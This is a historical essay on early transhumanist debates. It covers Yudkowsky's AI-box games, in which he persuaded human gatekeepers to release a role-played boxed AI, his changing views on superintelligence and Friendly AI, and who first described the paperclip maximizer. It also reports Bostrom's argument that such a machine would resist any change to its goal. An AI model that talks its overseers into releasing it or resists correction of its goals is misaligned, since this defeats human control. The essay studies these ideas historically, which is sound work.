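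Colin Hales suggested that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out of a box would never have ended up in one. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected other people to propose bigger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory. He said all such proposals would be "moot" if he could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in.

Yudkowsky reasoned that if a human can talk his way out of the box, a superintelligence certainly can. A win for him could therefore support his claim, but a loss would do little to weaken it, because a gatekeeper who resisted him might still give in to something far cleverer.

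His conclusion had also changed since 1999, when he recommended letting the AI out. In these messages he argued only that people should not count on being able to keep it in.

### The secrecy and Finney's proposal

When a subscriber called Zero Powers asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky answered, "Still secret. That's part of the point." He expected readers of a transcript to decide that they would not have been convinced. He thought people who did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to persuade themselves that it could not happen to them. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password".

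His worry was reasonable, since an argument that persuaded one person after hours of conversation may look weak to someone skimming it the next day. But the secrecy prevents anyone else from checking whether the gatekeeper misunderstood the rules, grew bored or gave in for some other reason unrelated to real AIs. Russell's digital signature is good evidence that he sent the message, but not of why he opened the box.

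Hal Finney suggested a way to learn more without publishing the conversations. He was impressed by the results and agreed that a superintelligence should be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but he wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. Although they said they were firmly committed, he asked why they wanted to keep the AI in and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed a public conversation with each gatekeeper before the game, in which other people could ask these questions and suggest further reasons for keeping the box shut. A change of mind would impress readers much more if they could see how convinced the gatekeeper had been.

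Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it next time. No such conversation appears in the accounts of his later games.

### Three more games

Yudkowsky played three more games, which he described in a 2008 blog post. After word of the first two spread, people offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into letting him out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won one game and lost two. He stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

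| Game | When | Gatekeeper | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 to the gatekeeper if the AI stayed in | AI released |
| 2 | July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 to the gatekeeper if the AI stayed in | AI released |
| 3 | By 2008 | Not named | Up to $5,000 from the gatekeeper if the AI got out | AI released |
| 4 and 5 | By 2008 | Russell Wallace and one other | Up to $5,000 from the gatekeeper if the AI got out | AI kept in |

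Wallace later commented that he had seriously considered whether to let the AI out but was never "on the verge of doing it".

The higher stakes may have made the later gatekeepers more stubborn, but the results are weak evidence of that. If the three wins were distributed at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would be wins 30% of the time.

Yudkowsky also thought the later gatekeepers were curious but not sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them. The first two games were supposed to test that conviction. Combining all five games therefore gives a fuller record of his results but mixes two somewhat different experiments.

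### How people retold the games

Several retellings mention only the two wins. Byzantine Laser's *The AI Box Experiment* introduced the games to a role-playing forum as two trials in which the researcher freed the AI. Arepo (2011) also knew of only two games when writing *AI in a box*, three years after Yudkowsky had reported the losses. The Advent Calendar of Curiosities still gave the same two results in 2017.

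These writers were not necessarily careless, because the original source itself gave an outdated score. Byzantine Laser linked to Yudkowsky's own page about the experiment, which, according to the sceptics' wiki, he had updated in other ways without ever adding the later games. Bostrom cited the experiment in 2003, which was probably too early for this to be a problem.

The wiki article and the *AI-Box Experiment* page both give the full record of three wins in five. The wiki article also says Yudkowsky beat his own "acolytes" and lost to outsiders. "Acolyte" is an odd description of McFadzean, who was already running the Extropians list when Yudkowsky was posting to it as a teenager.

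LessWrong's *ai boxing containment* is vaguer. It reports that Yudkowsky and another member, Justin Corwin, persuaded gatekeepers "on many - but not all - occasions", and counts five games for Yudkowsky and 26 for Corwin. The Alignment Forum has the same sentence, so the two pages are not independent sources. Corwin reportedly set no time limit and approached his own gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had approached him, so a combined total for the two men would mean little.

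The least accurate retelling is a 2016 article, *AI in a Box Experiment*, which calls McFadzean a playwright. The author probably confused him with another David McFadzean, who writes plays and co-created the television comedy *Home Improvement*. The article also states that gatekeepers kept the box locked in about 60% of the experiments. If this refers to Yudkowsky's five games, it reverses the result, because the AI got out in 60% of them.

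People also disagreed about what the games proved. Yudkowsky used the word "proves" in 2002. LessWrong's page more cautiously describes the experiment as a game meant to "explore the possible pitfalls" of boxing. On the role-playing forum, a poster called Arenamontanus thought the results supported the view that even an AI no more persuasive than a human would be hard to lock up. Another poster, a scientist, doubted that the games had taken place. Arenamontanus knew some of the people involved and vouched for their sincerity, but wanted somebody to run the experiment properly, because academics could cite it only as an anecdote.

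The wiki, the Advent Calendar and the forum all start the story with the games and leave out the threads of 1996 and 1999. The wiki does give an earlier origin, based on a LessWrong comment: Hannibal Lecter, the murderer in *The Silence of the Lambs*. Lecter may well have inspired the game, but Yudkowsky had been making the argument behind it since at least 1996. This fits the prediction that people will remember a long dispute as one founding moment. Starting in 2002 also hides Yudkowsky's change of conclusion, because readers will naturally assume he had always used the argument as a warning.

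### What five unpublished games can show

The games probably happened more or less as the players said. Russell and McFadzean reported their own defeats on a public mailing list, and someone inventing results to impress people would be unlikely to add two losses.

If so, they refute one strong claim, that nobody who had firmly decided to keep the box shut could be talked into opening it. A single example is enough, but only if the gatekeeper really had firmly decided. We have just the gatekeepers' word for that, which is why Finney wanted a public record of their reasons.

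The results are weak evidence of how often people would give in. By the usual statistical standard, two wins in two games are compatible with any underlying success rate from about 16% to 100%, and three wins in five with any from about 15% to 95%. These ranges also assume typical gatekeepers, and the gatekeepers may not have been typical. They were volunteers, and the first two came from mailing lists that Yudkowsky wrote to regularly, so they may have trusted him more than strangers would, or cared more about the subject.

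We also cannot tell from the results whether the gatekeepers made a mistake. Russell wrote that he "decided" to let Eliezer out. He may have been worn down, or he may have come to think that releasing the AI was right in the imaginary situation, as Yudkowsky had told the Extropians in 1999.

The games also tested only one arrangement, a single gatekeeper with the power to open the box. Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's objection that many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few get out that way, because a prison has rules and checks that keep any one guard from deciding alone. Others on the forum suggested using several guards, or ensuring that whoever talks to the AI has no power to free it.

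Whether one guard can open the box alone or all of them must agree could matter a great deal. Suppose three guards decide independently, and each has a 60% chance of giving in. The AI gets out about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) if any one of them can open the box, but about 22% of the time (0.6³) if all three must agree. Real guards would talk to one another, though, so an AI that had convinced one of them might find the other two easier to convince.

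## Yudkowsky's change of mind and the accounts given of it

In 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he would let an AI out of its box because this was the correct thing to do. He then began to doubt that a superintelligence would work out the right morality for itself, and by 2002 he was warning people not to count on keeping an AI in its box. He described the change in a series of blog posts in September 2008.

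His messages and essays from the time confirm the broad outline. They also show that from at least 1998 he thought a superintelligence might kill everyone. The main belief he later gave up was that a properly built one would do this only if that was the right thing to do.

### From "as fast as possible" to "spare atoms"

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced "Staring into the Singularity" to the list on 18 November 1996. He summed up its interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

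Within two years, Yudkowsky was criticizing his earlier view. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he recalled being sure in 1996 that "the Powers will be ethical", and assuming that he would therefore survive and become a Power himself. He was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this "precludes taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it. He asked whether it would be so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". He added that his dedication to the Singularity would be nearly the same at any probability of such outcomes from 0% to 90%.

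Clemmensen described a superintelligence that would destroy people because nobody had given it the goal of preserving them, whereas Yudkowsky described one that would destroy them after correctly concluding that something else mattered more.

His *Singularity Analysis*, from the same year, lists reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone. He gave a "moderate probability" to the idea that all goals have zero value, in which case a superintelligence would eventually realize this and stop doing anything. He gave a "low probability" to a pact under which superintelligences set aside a quintillionth of their capacity for the species that created them.

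### The argument with Bostrom

In December 1998 Bostrom agreed that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognize good and bad, but questioned whether it would act on that knowledge. He wanted the designers of a superintelligence to give it strong moral drives, linked to a moral system that placed great value on human survival. In 1996 he had worried mainly about malicious machines, but he was now proposing the kind of protective goal that Clemmensen's argument called for.

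On 4 December Yudkowsky admitted that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying. He said he was in a hurry because the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first. Apart from that risk, he did not morally care when it happened, as long as it was within the next thousand years.

Later in the exchange, Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that designers might get a value wrong or choose two that conflicted. He said he would prefer a quick death to life under a machine whose definition of "human" was too rigid, which might keep people alive forever and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. He hoped that a machine looking for correct answers would cancel out its makers' mistakes, and feared that one with imposed values would amplify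 them. He estimated a 1% chance that imposed values could make the difference between extermination and paradise.

Bostrom had added that "whether it's moral or not", people would want superintelligences to be kind to them. Yudkowsky replied that ensuring this kindness would be as immoral as torturing children to death. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom wanted to latch on to the truck and "get into the driver's seat". He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

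In February 1999 Yudkowsky set out the reasoning behind his confidence. Suppose a machine starts with no goals. Either at least one goal has value, or none has. If none has, all the machine's choices are equally good, so this possibility gives it no reason to choose one over another. It can therefore always act as if something is worth doing. If *p* is the probability that something has value, the expected value of an action is

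*p* × (its value if something has value) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

If one action would be worth 10 and another 5, the first action's expected value is higher by 0.5 when *p* is 0.1 and by 4.5 when *p* is 0.9. It is higher for any *p* above zero, so the machine does not need to know the exact value of *p* to choose between them.

Yudkowsky called this "a specific formal result". It shows that a machine that reasons this way can ignore the possibility that nothing has value, but not that the machine would find out what has value or care about it.

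Bostrom suggested a compromise in which designers could give the machine respect for human rights as a starting value and let it change that value once it was intelligent enough to know what it was doing. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this outcome to the debate, though "a lot happier" if the designers explained their reasons and let the machine form its own goals. He still worried that imposed goals might conflict with those the machine worked out for itself and drive it insane.

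### The race with nanotechnology

The following month, members argued about Yudkowsky's plans under the subject line "Yudkowsky's AI (again)". His main opponent was a subscriber called den Otter, who wanted to become superintelligent himself before anybody built an AI.

Yudkowsky based his case for speed on a forecast that survives in den Otter's reply. He thought humanity had at most a 30% chance of making it. His most realistic date for a self-improving "seed AI" to become superintelligent was 2020, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. On his most optimistic schedule, an AI project could succeed in 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003. In both cases, the war would come first unless someone sped up work on AI.

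Yudkowsky thought it "by no means certain" that AIs would be any more hostile than superintelligent humans, and wrote that people could not "afford to be choosy". Den Otter answered that they had to be choosy, and that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could take part in it. He also wanted a spaceship to escape in. Yudkowsky thought there was effectively no chance that some people would survive as superintelligences while others died, because anyone whose self survived would not kill the rest.

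Later that day, Yudkowsky wrote that neither he nor Lee Daniel Crocker, who had proposed boxing AIs in 1996, would do anything irrevocable until they were intelligent enough to reach the same truth from any starting point. But one possibility he listed for others to weigh was that even advanced superintelligences might be "sensitive to the initial conditions". If so, it would matter a great deal who built the first one and what goals they gave it. In March 1999 he still thought a newly enhanced human running amok was the greater danger.

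Yudkowsky also returned to the idea of a pact. He wrote that if killing off humanity would scare other species away from their own Singularities, it might be logical to spend an octillionth of the available resources on keeping humans running. In that case, he said, he would commit suicide to free up his share.

Yudkowsky opposed attempts to restrict AI because he thought that suppressing a dangerous technology only did more damage. In September 1999, he warned in *Principle of Nonsuppression* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that if people sabotaged each other's projects, nanotechnology or "insane Powers" might destroy them all.

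Yudkowsky's essays from around 2000 made the same case to a wider audience. *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described humanity's role as "to become or create our successors", which leaves open whether people would survive. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000) announced a detailed strategy on 1 January 2000, with a target date of 2010.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed an open-source AI project and a new industry selling AI that would help programmers write and debug code. A non-profit Singularity Institute would support the work. Yudkowsky preferred 2005 to 2010, because AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. He also wanted supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI and to evade any that succeeded, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

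### Giving the machine goals

In January 2000 Yudkowsky gave a 50% chance that superintelligences would be nice, or that there was no objective morality and people could program them freely. In the second case, their kindness would depend on the programmers.

Two months later, Yudkowsky reopened the argument with den Otter. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, he recommended that den Otter support the creation of a "Sysop Mind" whose goals would let den Otter achieve his own, whatever they were. A Sysop was a superintelligence that would run the physical world much as an operating system runs a computer. Yudkowsky admitted a significant probability that something would override the Sysop's original goals, but den Otter did not believe in objective goals and so had less reason to expect this. Yudkowsky made the proposal four months before he founded the Singularity Institute.

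On 15 June 2001 the institute launched its main statement on the subject, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as something people had to design. He described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity". He defined Friendly AI as producing actions that benefit and do not harm humans, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The design could not rely on the AI being unintelligent or believing false information, since such methods would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain the AI.

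Yudkowsky did not want to write a list of rules. He thought a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer was wrong about what was right, and a "truly perfect" AI would do so even if all the programmers were wrong. He still hoped, in part, that the machine would correct its makers. But he now also wanted it to be sensitive to its programmers' intentions and to keep to the intuitive aspects of friendliness, "such as not killing off humans".

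The book also shows that Minsky's Riemann hypothesis example was in use by 2001. In its version, the AI turns the whole solar system into computers. Yudkowsky presented this as an objection a sceptic might raise. He replied that everyone hearing the story knows the behaviour is unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood how people make such judgements might avoid it.

Yudkowsky had not entirely given up on objective morality. In January 2002, his essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002) explained how people could enjoy themselves forever without running out of new problems. He warned that if there was an objective morality, fun would probably have nothing to do with it, which would make the essay irrelevant.

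### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2008

The 2008 posts were lessons in clear thinking that used Yudkowsky's younger selves as examples, under names such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2000". *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) described his first doubt. The next two posts, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* and *My Naturalistic Awakening*, covered his slow retreat and final break with his earlier views.

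Yudkowsky did not claim to have checked his account. He wrote that he could not stand reading his old work, that people who were present had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure what order the important events happened in, "let alone what year". The dated documents can establish some of that order.

| Date in the 2008 posts | What Yudkowsky recalled | Evidence from the time |
|---|---|---|
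| 1997 | Any superintelligence would do what was right | He was sure of this in September 1998, but in December 1996 he had written about malevolent superintelligences |
| Between 1997 and 2000 | He had a "formal" argument for ignoring the possibility that life is meaningless | He explained it to Bostrom in February 1999 |
| 2000 | He realized that people might want to live even if life is meaningless | Bostrom had made a similar point in December 1998; no known message records the realization |
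| 2000 | He worried about being fair to Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute | Undocumented |
| 2001 | Friendly AI was a contingency plan | *Creating Friendly AI* presents it as essential |
| 2002 | He was not yet sure that his old plan would have failed | His January 2002 essay still allows for an objective morality |
| After a draft he wrote in 2002 | An unfinished story gave him the idea of an "optimization process" | He used the term in May 2004; he had not released the story by 2008 |

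### When the doubt began

By Yudkowsky's account, it occurred to him in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless". At first he dismissed the thought, reasoning that if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people who felt this way would have a reason to oppose his project. He also asked himself whether Atkins, who was paying for the work, would want to die in a meaningless universe. He decided that he owed Atkins a backup plan, and this led him to think in detail about how to put a morality into a machine.

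The thought undermines his formal argument because it gives value to something even if nothing has objective value, a case he had scored as zero. Suppose that, if anything has objective value, taking people apart is worth 10 and sparing them is worth 5. By the old argument, the machine should always take them apart. But if people's wish to live is worth 5 even when nothing has objective value, sparing them is worth 5 for certain. Taking them apart is worth 10 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that anything has objective value, so the machine should spare them unless *p* is more than 0.5.

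Bostrom had told Yudkowsky almost the same thing in December 1998, when he wrote that people would want superintelligences to be kind to them whether or not this was moral. In the 2008 version, nobody else suggests the idea. Yudkowsky may have forgotten the message, or the point may have mattered to him only once he had a funder to answer to. Either way, Bostrom deserves credit for the earlier surviving statement. Yudkowsky was also wrong to write that his strategies up to 2000 had been formed in the "total absence" of Friendly AI as a consideration, because he had already considered and rejected the idea, though he did not yet have the name for it.

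The part about Atkins cannot be the whole explanation either. Yudkowsky recalled that Atkins was already paying for the institute, but it did not exist until July 2000. Yudkowsky had proposed the Sysop four months earlier, in March, to a man who wanted to survive regardless of what morality required. He may still have been right that the detailed work came later, because the Sysop message does not explain how to give a machine goals that last.

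### How dangerous he thought AI was

Yudkowsky's least accurate claim was that he had once considered all movement towards superintelligence "a pure good without a hint of danger". He had written in 1998 about humans being taken apart for spare atoms, and in 1999 he warned of insane Powers. In March 2000 he told den Otter, according to den Otter's reply, that there was "a significant chance that AIs will indeed wipe us out".

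The phrase is only partly defensible if he meant moral danger. Even human extinction would be for the best if a superintelligence always did what was right, but an insane Power would not do what was right. The phrase makes the error that Ross's theory predicts for conversion stories. Yudkowsky was also teaching a lesson, and a complete mistake illustrates it better than a partial one.

Yudkowsky was more accurate in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, where he wrote that he had never quite admitted that his 1997 design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". He had often admitted that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, but had not accepted that it might do so without any purpose.

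### The final break

By Yudkowsky's account, he had been thinking of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind behind it. Comparing the three led him to the general idea of an optimization process, which steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

This made it harder to believe that intelligence leads to morality. A process that merely steers the future could steer it anywhere, depending on its utility function. It has no reason to check whether its goal is wise, though people imagine that an agent pursuing a goal could do so. Yudkowsky concluded that his old design would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

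Yudkowsky wrote that he had missed this for six years, which would put his change of mind in 2003 if he was counting from 1997. He reportedly also dated it to late 2002. In a document current as of May 2004, he wrote that it was more accurate to call a Friendly AI a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" (Yudkowsky, 2004), so he had the idea by then. No known message from 2002 or 2003 settles the date, and some messages from that period are missing from the Extropians archive.

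One commenter remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said, and recalled "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in late 2000 or early 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* was officially released in June 2001, but several drafts had circulated earlier. The commenter was probably remembering when Yudkowsky first publicly treated safety as a problem, while Yudkowsky was describing when he fully understood his mistake.

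### How much he changed

Yudkowsky was right that his strategy changed less than his beliefs. He recalled that in 2001 he repeated his old arguments against banning technologies and still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. The contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and "relinquishment" (giving up a technology) with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus.

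He also remembered giving up the open-source project of 1999, and presented this as the only thing his new concern about danger had changed. But in the note he added to *The Plan to Singularity*, last modified in April 2001, he gave as his main reason that a better understanding of seed AI had persuaded him a small private team might be enough. Safety may have played a part, but he did not mention it there.

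In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought the usual arguments against government regulation were "more or less correct", although he had more sympathy for people who feared technology. By January 2026 he wanted a global treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. This is a bigger change in policy than any he made between 1996 and 2002, and the 2008 posts were written too early to explain it.

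### How others tell the story

In March 2000, Den Otter gave an early hostile account of Yudkowsky's position, summarizing it as a significant chance that AIs would wipe people out, "but hey, that's cool as long as they find the meaning of life". Yudkowsky replied that he had actually said people would have to face the risk sooner or later, and that facing it sooner left less time for something else to kill them. Den Otter's wording was a caricature, but it had some basis, since Yudkowsky had asked in 1998 whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater.

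Friendly retellings can be misleading too. In 2012, LessWrong's *[SEQ RERUN] Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* reproduced a summary from the site's wiki, according to which a contingency plan allowed Yudkowsky to "move gradually towards better ideas". That is accurate but incomplete, and it makes a criticism sound closer to praise. Yudkowsky's main complaint in the original post was that he had moved too gradually. By admitting his mistake a little at a time, he had avoided rethinking his plans.

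Editors also updated the names when they turned the posts into a book. In the original, the Yudkowsky of 2001 promises that "the Singularity Institute" will start coding once it has the money. The book changes the name to "MIRI", the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the organization adopted more than a decade after 2001. The editors also replaced "the Singularity" with "the intelligence explosion". These changes make the text easier for new readers, but also make the young Yudkowsky sound less like a Singularitarian.

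Former list members More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky discussed AI online on 9 January 2026. Mindplex's reviewer, who belongs to the transhumanist camp, wrote that Yudkowsky used to be an evangelist for superintelligence "but then changed his mind very radically". The review quotes nothing from the 1990s to support this. The description is broadly right, but it omits the years in between, when he feared superintelligence but still hoped to build it. The reviewer does mention that Yudkowsky later abandoned Friendly AI, which he now considers a failed project because nobody can see how today's AI systems work inside.

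In the discussion, More argued that AI might save people who are now dying of old age. Yudkowsky had raised a similar point in 1998, when he asked Bostrom whether 150,000 deaths a day were a reason to push harder for the Singularity. Yudkowsky himself wanted to hurry because of the risk of extinction. In January, Vita-More told the others, "We've known each other for decades", and "We're not aligned."

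Critics outside the old mailing lists usually discuss Yudkowsky as part of a larger history. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres connected transhumanism, Extropianism and several later movements in a 2024 article, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Adam Becker criticized Silicon Valley's visions of the future in *More Everything Forever* (2025).

In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius discussed this history with Torres. Torres argued that the idea of existential risk had reversed people's priorities, making the loss of humanity's potential seem worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* from 2007 to 2010, remembered hearing mostly about life extension and other enhancements. Neither of them quoted any old documents in the exchange.

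*The Plan to Singularity* supports Torres's account of the priorities. Yudkowsky defined failure there as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system, which would prevent the Singularity forever. He wrote that billions of deaths "would probably count as at least a partial failure". But he wrote this two years before Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, so some transhumanists had these priorities before the term became common. Sirius's memory does not contradict this, since a magazine editor in 2007 would have heard from different people.

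A later reader of Yudkowsky's early plans concluded that the Singularity Institute's original purpose was to speed up the Singularity so that it would arrive before nanotechnology killed everyone. This fairly describes the institute Yudkowsky proposed in January 2000, but it is incomplete for the one he founded in July. By then he had suggested giving the AI goals that would let people survive, and the institute published *Creating Friendly AI* within a year.

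In December 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that it was immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind, and this is the easiest of his old lines to misuse. Quoted alone, it sounds as if he wanted them to be cruel. He was objecting to forcing kindness on them even if kindness was wrong, and he feared that a badly defined rule would trap people in something worse than death. In another message he denied ever proposing to exterminate humanity himself and said that he wanted superintelligences to make such decisions. But a defender who supplies this context should also quote the rest of his position, that he was willing to accept a superintelligence's decision that everyone should die.

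## Who invented the paperclip maximizer and what it meant

By early 2003 Yudkowsky was warning the Extropians about AIs that would pursue worthless goals with great intelligence. On 11 March he described such a machine as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". This is the earliest surviving mention of the paperclip maximizer. Less than five months later, Bostrom presented a conference paper that used the same example.

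People still disagree about which of them thought of it. They also disagree about what it meant, because Yudkowsky now says that most people have misunderstood it. The surviving texts don't establish who was first, but they support neither the popular version, in which somebody asks an AI for paperclips, nor the claim that the example was originally about inner alignment.

### The two texts of 2003

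Yudkowsky mentioned the paperclips in passing. Someone had listed several qualities that a hostile AI might have, including intelligence, and he replied that he would be less disturbed if he expected it to have any of the others. He added that making endless paperclips seems "stupid" to us only because we judge it with "our full moral architectures". A machine without human values would have no reason to judge it that way. He did not present the example as a new idea or explain how an AI might come to have such a goal.

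People who quote the passage usually leave out the message he was answering, so it is hard to tell which qualities he meant. Consciousness was probably one of them. Elsewhere in the thread he gave AIXI-tl as an example of a system that would be "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". AIXI-tl is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that picks the actions it expects to earn the most reward, with limits on the length and running time of the programs it considers.

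The message also suggests that by March 2003 Yudkowsky had probably made his final break with the belief that intelligence leads to morality. It states the conclusion he drew from the idea of an "optimization process", though it does not use his term.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) mentions paperclips twice, first in a list of ways superintelligence differs from other technologies. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might want only to serve humanity and have no wish to rebel, or its sole goal might be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal.

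He explained the resistance a few pages later. A machine judges the option of changing its goal by the goal it has at the time. Suppose it expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a thousand if it lets its programmers replace that goal with one of helping people. Its goal when it chooses is still to make paperclips, so it refuses the change. Bostrom meant this mainly as reassurance, because by the same reasoning a machine that started out friendly would try to stay friendly. Anders Sandberg had predicted in 1996 that a flexible AI would probably change whatever goals it began with. Bostrom's argument is a direct answer to that worry, at least for machines with one clearly defined top goal. He admitted that humans may not have such a goal.

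In the second passage, Bostrom discussed how people might fail to build a superintelligence that cared about everyone. Its creators might make it serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". That mistake could produce a machine whose goal was to make paperclips, and which turned "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. He thought a subtler mistake might produce a world that looked good to us now but had permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. He ended by warning people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it".

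The paper nevertheless recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to take this risk eventually, and that a superintelligence could then protect people from other dangers, such as a war fought with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had made much the same case for speed in 1999. LessWrong's encyclopedia entries cite Bostrom's paper for the paperclip example but omit its recommendation. A reader who knew only the example would probably think the paper opposed building superintelligence.

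### Checking the dates

Much of the detailed chronology comes from a LessWrong reply by someone who had asked the AI model Claude to research it. Most of the dates that can be checked against other evidence match it.

Another LessWrong user had already given 11 March 2003 as the date of Yudkowsky's message and linked to it. Its address in Wei Dai's copy of the Extropians archive includes "0303", the code for March 2003. (The message also narrows the gap before the extropy-chat archive to less than seven months.)

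The dates of Bostrom's conference, 28 July to 2 August 2003, come from a library catalogue entry for the proceedings. His own copy of the paper gives the same proceedings title, year and page numbers, but not the days. The Internet Archive's copy of his homepage from 29 July has no link to the paper, but the copy from 5 August does, as we would expect if he uploaded it just after the conference.

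The reply also reported that Bostrom's web version was identical in copies saved between August 2003 and April 2004. It did change at other times. A note on the current version describes it as slightly revised from the printed paper, and somebody has since updated its links. Another copy of Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* still has the old links and a misprint, "perseveres" for "preserves", that the current version corrects. Both paperclip passages are identical in these two copies, so the later changes did not affect them, though the printed wording may differ slightly.

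### Why the earlier date is not enough

Yudkowsky's message came 139 days before the conference opened, but Bostrom could have written his paperclip sentences before then, perhaps even in 2002. People write conference papers well before they present them, and the organizers would have wanted his some time before July.

In his list of references, Bostrom dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, although the Singularity Institute published it in 2001. Presumably he consulted the website in 2003, which would mean he was still working on the references that year. He may have written the rest of the paper earlier.

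The reply reported no mention of paperclips on SL4 or the Extropians list before March 2003. This makes an earlier message less likely but does not rule one out. A search for "paperclips" could miss a message about "paper clips" or tiny metal shapes, and no search of a public list would find the idea if it came up in a private email or over dinner.

The first known discussion of the paperclip maximizer on SL4 dates from June 2004. Members already treated the idea as familiar, so they must have come across it somewhere else. Some may have read Bostrom's paper or Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians. Bostrom was also a guest in SL4's chat room on 18 September 2003, about six weeks after his paper went online, but there is no evidence that he talked about paperclips.

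### How the credit moved

For years, LessWrong's member-written wiki credited Bostrom, and its *Paperclip maximizer* entry stated that the idea was "First described by Bostrom (2003)". But in July 2011 one member, Carl Shulman, posted a link under a title that included the phrase "Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario".

The entry later moved to a new wiki, where anyone can read its history. GreaterWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, a copy on an alternative site for reading LessWrong, shows that the entry still had its original name on 23 September 2020. The editor Raymond Arnold later renamed it and changed the attribution to "First discussed in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom (circa 2003)". In his next edit he changed this to "First mentioned by Yudkowsky on the extropian's mailing list". Both edits were in place by 5 April 2023 and appear in the revision history of Alignment Forum's *Squiggle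 Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*.

Arnold cited no record of the conversations, and nobody seems to have published an account of any. They are plausible, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had known each other for years and Bostrom's paper refers to two of Yudkowsky's works.

Read literally, the newest version credits Yudkowsky with mentioning a "squiggle maximizer" in 2003, when he wrote about paperclips. The renaming was also incomplete. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* defines the machine as one that values molecular squiggles, but a few paragraphs later the machine is trying to increase "the number of paperclips". The entry credits Yudkowsky with having the idea first, but still describes it partly in Bostrom's words, quoting his phrase about turning the earth and then space into paperclip factories.

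Outside LessWrong, Bostrom usually gets the credit. Wikipedia has attributed the thought experiment to him, and so does *the misfit prodigy*. People seem to credit whichever of the two is better known in their own circle. This only weakly supports the prediction that credit moves to famous people, because no earlier statement by an obscure person is known.

### Yudkowsky's memory of an earlier message

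In February 2018, the podcast host Sam Harris discussed the origin of the paperclip maximizer with Yudkowsky. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky said. He explained that people had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea had plausibly begun, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips".

The surviving evidence supports his careful claim, since his message is still the earliest known one on either list. But he allowed that the idea might have started elsewhere. The wiki's statement that he mentioned it first omits this possibility.

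In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the email in which he first wrote about "losing control of an AI's utility function" and that function turning out to be best satisfied by "tiny molecules shaped like paperclips". He thought he had sent it to the Extropians or SL4 mailing list.

The March 2003 message does not fit this description, because it mentions neither molecules nor anyone losing control of a utility function. Nobody is known to have found a message that fits, although the website described in *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* has made the Extropians' messages easier to search since he made the offer.

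Yudkowsky's offer of money for the message suggests that he sincerely remembers writing it. It doesn't show that he remembers it correctly, since in the September 11 study, confidence was a poor guide to consistency. He was trying to recall one of the very many emails he had sent 20 years before, and by 2023 he had been explaining the example in terms of molecules for several years. He could have read that explanation back into an earlier message. He could also be right. The email may be in the missing part of the archive, or it may describe the molecules without using the word "paperclip".

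### From paperclips to squiggles

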